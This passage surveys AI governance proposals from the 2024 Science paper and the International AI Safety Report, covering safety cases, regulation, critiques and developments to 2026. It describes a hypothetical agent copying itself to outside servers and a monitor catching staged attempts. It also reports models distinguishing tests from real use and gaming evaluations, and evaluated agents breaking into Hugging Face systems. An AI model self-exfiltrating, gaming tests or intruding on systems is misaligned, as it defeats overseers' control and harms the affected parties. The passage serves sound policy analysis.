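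"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" first recommends that governments set up expert institutions that can act quickly, with far more funding than almost any plan at the time provided. These institutions should concentrate on the few most powerful systems and spare academic research and small, predictable models. Regulators should require developers to register their most advanced systems and report incidents. They should also protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. External auditors should have on-site access from the start of a model's development and be able to inspect its internal workings and retrain it, since a model may have abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

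Developers should be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, such as those that could evade human control, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt their development or use. Governments should also be able to control access and require security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

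Many of these rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can therefore support the same law. Someone who doesn't expect dangerous systems until 2050 gives up little by accepting strict rules that apply only once such systems exist. Until the laws are ready, companies should make "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous abilities in their models.

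### How a safety case works

Automatic rules work only if somebody notices that a model has become dangerous. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a different prompt or a little more training may bring it out. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted the developer to carry the burden of proof through a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks will stay within acceptable limits. They took the practice from aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case identifies the hazards, describes the protections, and makes claims that evidence could prove false.

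Suppose a company wants to release an agent that manages customers' computer systems, and one hazard is that the agent copies itself to a server outside the company's control. The company's main claim is that this will not happen during the first year of use. It might support the claim with three others:

1. The agent is bad at the task. Specialists who retrained it to copy itself still failed in every attempt.
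2. The agent can't reach the necessary files, because they are on machines with no connection to the ones it manages.
3. If the first two claims are wrong, a monitoring system will stop the copying in time. It caught 49 of 50 attempts that the company staged.

The regulator decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable and hires its own experts to attack the argument. They might point out that the specialists had only a week, or that all 50 staged attempts used the same trick. If a single login opens both the file store and the monitoring system, the second and third claims could fail together. The company would then have to fix the argument or keep the agent off the market, and it would be liable if a claim later proved false.

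If the evidence is inconclusive, a company that must make a safety case may not proceed, because it has to show first that the risk is low enough. Under ordinary testing, it may proceed unless somebody finds a danger. Bengio and colleagues also thought that nobody yet knew how to make highly advanced autonomous systems safe or test them properly. If that is right, no honest developer could write a convincing safety case for such a system, and the requirement would amount to a ban until researchers solved those problems.

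### Changes between the preprint and *Science*

Safety cases were the largest addition to the October 2023 text. The main changes were these:

| Subject | First preprint | *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| Research problems | Five | Nine |
| Outside access to models | For regulators, before release | Also for external auditors, from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | Not explicitly on developers | On developers, through safety cases |
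| Capability-based rules | Standards depend on a model's capabilities | Requirements tighten automatically and relax if progress slows |
| Most dangerous systems | Governments can license and pause development | Governments can also halt use and restrict autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues had already taken some of these steps in a revised preprint, where they added inclusive development to the research problems and wrote that companies should have to show that their plans kept risks acceptable. They also softened the first preprint's claim that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. The *Science* version calls the frameworks for AI "far less developed". By then the US president had issued an executive order on AI and the EU had agreed on its AI Act.

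### Objections and replies

Many critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. This argument appeared in an Undark opinion piece about an earlier statement on extinction risk, which Bengio and Hinton had also signed. According to the piece, people could in theory attend to both kinds of harm, but money and attention are finite. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly holds that more urgent harms should come first. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil criticized the quality of the evidence, finding "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI.

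Bengio and colleagues replied in advance that this was "not a question of either/or", since present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. They cited *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 magazine article by Brauner and Chan whose full title adds that this is no reason to stop talking about present harms. The reply works well for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which would expose a discriminatory hiring tool as readily as a dangerous agent. It works less well for research budgets, because a grant for testing alignment can't also pay for an audit of welfare software. They had no full answer on the quality of evidence. They argued for acting early because evidence of an irreversible loss of control would come too late to be useful. That is a reason for precaution, but it isn't evidence that such a loss is likely.

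Some developers and commentators raised a different worry in TIME, that licensing favours large companies because they can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", since only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Co-author Stuart Russell answered that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants still open every year. A newcomer that wants to compete with the leading AI companies would still need a licence, but the cost of applying is probably minor for a company that can afford a billion-dollar supercomputer. Bengio himself raised a more serious danger, that large companies would use their influence to keep the rules weak.

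Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the premise of rapid change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. Reorganising work is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to adapt. They prefer making society resilient to restricting who may build AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power.

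The *Science* paper came out a year earlier, but it contains two partial answers. Competition may push organisations to hand decisions to AI sooner than is wise, and rules that relax when progress slows would impose little burden if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A third answer is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous once a few criminals have it, even if most firms are still working out how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use the same model to find and close the holes first. The dispute depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The answer may differ between software and biology, because a company can repair software in days but can't fix biological vulnerabilities that quickly.

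### Law and company practice by the end of 2026

The EU AI Act includes several of the measures that Bengio and colleagues wanted, but the *Science* paper can't have shaped it, because the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024, before the paper appeared. Under the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European AI Office, where Brauner now works, applies these rules. The Act's main trigger is the amount of computation, whereas the paper's is the appearance of dangerous abilities. The closest equivalent to a safety case is in the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree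 to give the Commission a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

In the United States, states acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. New York adopted a similar law that December. These laws cover much of the reporting proposed in the paper. Like the EU Act, they do not require developers to get a licence before training a model or to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety.

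Two companies have gone further on outside access than these laws require. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, and kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for delays in publication. These arrangements resemble the on-site access proposed in the paper, but the companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to make access compulsory.

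The if-then commitments, by contrast, have weakened. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, was among the best-known examples. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that November the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement criticised the decision. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, described the policy's revision in March as the most significant so far. Bengio and colleagues had wanted such commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. Neither the EU Act nor the California law contains an automatic duty to pause that could replace the commitment Anthropic dropped.

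## The International AI Safety Report and Mindermann's role in it

In the *Science* paper, Bengio, Mindermann and their co-authors recommended policies to governments. Bengio and Mindermann were also working on a report whose rules forbade policy recommendations. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 had agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and the British government, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. In a February 2024 press release, the government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one inspiration for the project's principles.

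An interim version of the International AI Safety Report, by 75 experts, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates appeared in October and November 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi.

### Who decides the text

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as Chair, has the final say on what the report covers, who writes it and how it reads. He appoints a writing group to draft the chapters and senior advisers, most of them professors, to guide the writers. The countries invited to Bletchley, the UN, the EU and the OECD can each nominate one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. A secretariat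 at Britain's AI Security Institute collects the comments and coordinates the edits.

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent early drafts to outside specialists. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers and the Chair chose which comments to accept. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions. AI companies can therefore comment on how the report describes the risks of their products, but they can't veto the description.

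If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so one government can hold up a sentence. No government can do this to the AI report, but as a result the report doesn't commit any government to anything.

Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to object in 2024. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version, has a page of differing views, where Seoighe criticised the report's negative tone and its lack of an assessment of human rights. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, has no such page, though Seoighe was still on the panel. Its opening pages add a sentence saying that AI helps people and organisations most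 of the time, possibly in response to him.

Seoighe had less success on human rights, where his objection changed little in the text he was advising on. The first edition has chapters on bias and privacy but none on human rights as such. The second dropped those two chapters and left human rights to a new UN scientific panel. In July 2026, two years after Seoighe's objection, the panel made human rights part of one of the seven subjects in its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

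### Why there are no recommendations

The rules require the report to be neutral on policy. In the first edition, Bengio and his team explained that policymakers have to choose how to balance AI's opportunities against its risks, and how cautious to be when a risk is unclear. Evidence can only inform those choices. Neutrality probably had a practical purpose too, since experts from China, the EU and the United States could agree on a summary of research far more easily than their governments could have agreed on a law.

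The restriction applies to the report, not its writers. According to the text of *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that it faced an unprecedented threat from AI and that the leading companies had no convincing technical solutions. A disclaimer in each edition separates the report from the Chair's own views, but a sceptical reader may still wonder how far the Chair, who has the final say, can set those views aside.

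### What Mindermann did

Mindermann was scientific lead of both the interim report and the first full edition. The 2024 rules don't mention this post. The first edition directs questions about its content to the scientific lead and the secretariat, which suggests he was responsible for the substance of the whole report. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German non-profit, was lead writer.

At the time, Mindermann was a postdoctoral researcher with Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He has said little publicly about the work, so it is difficult to connect any particular finding with his own judgement. His Bluesky profile gives his role in one line, and on the day of publication he reposted a thread announcing the report.

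Mindermann had a smaller role in the second edition. Its lead writers were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. The second Key Update (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) lists Mindermann and Privitera in the writing group, each as "Interim Lead 2026". The second edition lists them as advisers to the Chair during the planning phase (February to July 2025) and as consultants after that, and gives Mindermann's title as Scientific Adviser. The two descriptions probably refer to the same job.

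### What the first edition concluded

In 2019 the best language models could rarely write a coherent paragraph, but by the end of 2024 they could write computer programs and hold long conversations. Bengio and his team attributed most of this progress to scaling. Each year, developers had been training leading models with about four times as much computation and 2.5 times as much data as the year before. If the trend continued, some models at the end of 2026 would take roughly 100 times as much computation to train as the largest models of 2023.

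The experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Their main dispute was whether more scaling would fix the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability in long tasks on a computer. Forecasting became harder still with inference scaling, a newer technique in which a trained model uses more computation on each problem, for example by writing out intermediate steps and correcting them.

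Both editions divide the risks into three classes, but the second covers fewer subjects:

| Class of risk | Chapters in 2025 | Chapters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
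| Systemic risks | Jobs; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

The evidence in 2025 was uneven. Scams, sexual images made without consent and biased output were well established, although nobody had reliable figures on how common some of these harms were. The evidence on biological weapons came from tests rather than actual attacks. One AI system had sometimes written better plans for producing such weapons than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its estimate of the risk from "low" to "medium". Carrying out a plan would still have required materials and expertise that a chatbot can't supply. Much of the relevant research is classified.

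Experts disagreed most about loss of control, which the first edition defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Nearly all accepted that the systems of the time were not capable of this. Some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability modest but the consequences serious enough to warrant attention. On employment, many economists expected new jobs to offset some or even all of the losses.

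The safeguards all had serious weaknesses. Developers mostly tested models with spot checks, which can miss dangers because real use differs from the test. In adversarial training, developers expose a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, but attackers could find new ones with low to moderate effort. Training on human feedback could even make matters worse on hard questions by rewarding errors that people fail to notice. No method offered the numerical estimates of risk that engineers have in other safety-critical fields.

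### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his team described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for clear evidence, the harm may arrive before any protection is ready. Their example was cheating with AI at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

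A simplified calculation shows why waiting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a danger emerges with probability p and would cause harm H, and that a measure costing C would prevent a share e of that harm. The measure is worth taking if

p × e × H > C

A government that waits learns more about p, but e may fall in the meantime. If H = 1,000 and C = 20, a measure that prevents half the harm is worth its cost even when p is only 0.1, because its expected benefit is 50. If p later rises to 1 but the measure can by then prevent only 1% of the harm, its benefit is 10 and it is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows p or e precisely, so two reasonable governments can look at the same evidence and decide differently.

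The first edition describes two partial remedies, which correspond to the if-then commitments and safety cases in the *Science* paper. Both depend on reliable tests. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only during tests may never trigger an if-then commitment.

The second edition adds that acting early can also entrench a bad measure. In July 2026, according to Xinhua, the UN panel described the same dilemma. Bengio is one of that panel's two co-chairs, so this shows the idea spreading but does not independently confirm it.

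### The 2026 edition and what overtook it

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is most limited there. They added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. They also added a chapter on societal resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

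Parts of the edition became outdated within months. It states that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. METR's standard is more lenient, since it requires a model to succeed only half the time, but by that standard the figure was about an hour in March 2025.

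The edition cites AI's gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The estimate of at least 700 million weekly users is also out of date, as more than a billion people now use AI. Of the expert views on progress in the first edition, the expectation of a slowdown has proved least accurate.

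The finding on loss of control is harder to judge. The second edition repeats that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that people might lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, was able to pursue that goal, and nothing around it stopped it. He said all three conditions were present in this incident, outside the laboratory.

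People did stop the agents, so the incident doesn't meet the report's definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The UN panel defines the term more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident comes much closer to meeting that definition. It makes the February finding far less reassuring, without refuting it.

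### Criticism and replies

Critics have objected to the report's choice of risks since Seoighe did so in 2024, and the narrower scope of the 2026 edition makes their objections stronger. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword to that second edition that safety in India and the Global South depends partly on fair access to data and computing power. The first edition had a chapter on the global divide in AI research, including unequal access to computing power, but the second does not. Bengio and colleagues reply that they want to complement the UN panel, which covers broader effects. That avoids duplication, but a minister who reads only the safety report will now learn little about bias or privacy.

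The writing group is also less international than the panel. Of the first edition's 28 writers, two worked for organisations based in Asia, and none gave an affiliation in Africa or Latin America. The Chair, the scientific lead and at least five of the senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the *Science* paper. But Bengio also appointed people who disagree with him, including Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer for both editions.

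Keeping the report current has been a problem from the start. The first edition covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests. Bengio had to add a note at the front, admitting that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach.

The Key Updates were a response to the field moving too fast for a single annual report, as the Chair's office acknowledged in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second covered risk management and technical safeguards (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The updates shortened the delay, but METR's figures suggest that even two a year would leave some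 numbers badly out of date.

The report has had little visible effect on the summits it was written for. Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington said in his lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, that the report should have informed the discussion in Paris but did not. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, although Britain had commissioned the report and runs its secretariat. Lawfare describes a similar change at the G7, where leaders have put less emphasis on safety and more on prosperity.

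A defender could answer that the report makes no recommendations for a summit to adopt, so its success shouldn't be judged by summit declarations. Clare described a more modest aim to China Daily, saying that policymakers should try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation", whatever their views on policy.

### The American withdrawal and use by governments

The United States still had a member on the Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025, a lawyer from the Commerce Department, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The second edition's list of countries omits the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of nations that nominated a panel member at 29, down from 30 for the first edition.

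Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. The United States gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The United States may have declined because it generally dislikes international rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that in September 2025 it told the UN Security Council that it opposed all multilateral AI governance. It could therefore have withdrawn without disputing any of the findings, but this is a guess.

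The withdrawal could not block publication, because the rules don't require any government's approval. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, so the main practical effect may be that no member is responsible for promoting them in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Governments have praised the report, but there is no clear public example of one changing a law or a budget because of it. In their joint foreword to the first edition, the British and French ministers responsible for AI called it a "landmark report". The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names the Australians who took part but does not show any effect on policy.

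The safety report also now competes with the UN panel's report. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN panel's report informed the discussion when all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UK government (2025) agreed in January 2025 to run the safety report's secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent international home for it. When the second edition came out a year later, the secretariat was still at the AI Security Institute.
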